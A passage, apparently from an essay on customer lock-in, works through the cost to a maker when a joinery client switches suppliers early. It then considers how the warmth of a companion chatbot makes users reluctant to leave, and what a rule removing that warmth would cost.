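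Easier switching can also make a maker less willing to invest in a new customer. Suppose the maker spends £240 learning the joinery's habits and expects to recover it at £10 a month over two years. If the joinery takes that work to a rival after three months, the maker loses £210. The maker would probably start charging for the setup in advance. The joinery would then see what it was paying for the setup and get to keep the result, but a firm short of cash might prefer the old arrangement.

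Emotional attachment is harder to separate from its benefits. The maker of a companion chatbot can let users export their messages and memories, but the warmth that makes the companion comforting also makes it painful to give up. A rule that removed this warmth to protect some users, whom the maker can't always identify, would also take it from users who have friends and simply enjoy the company.
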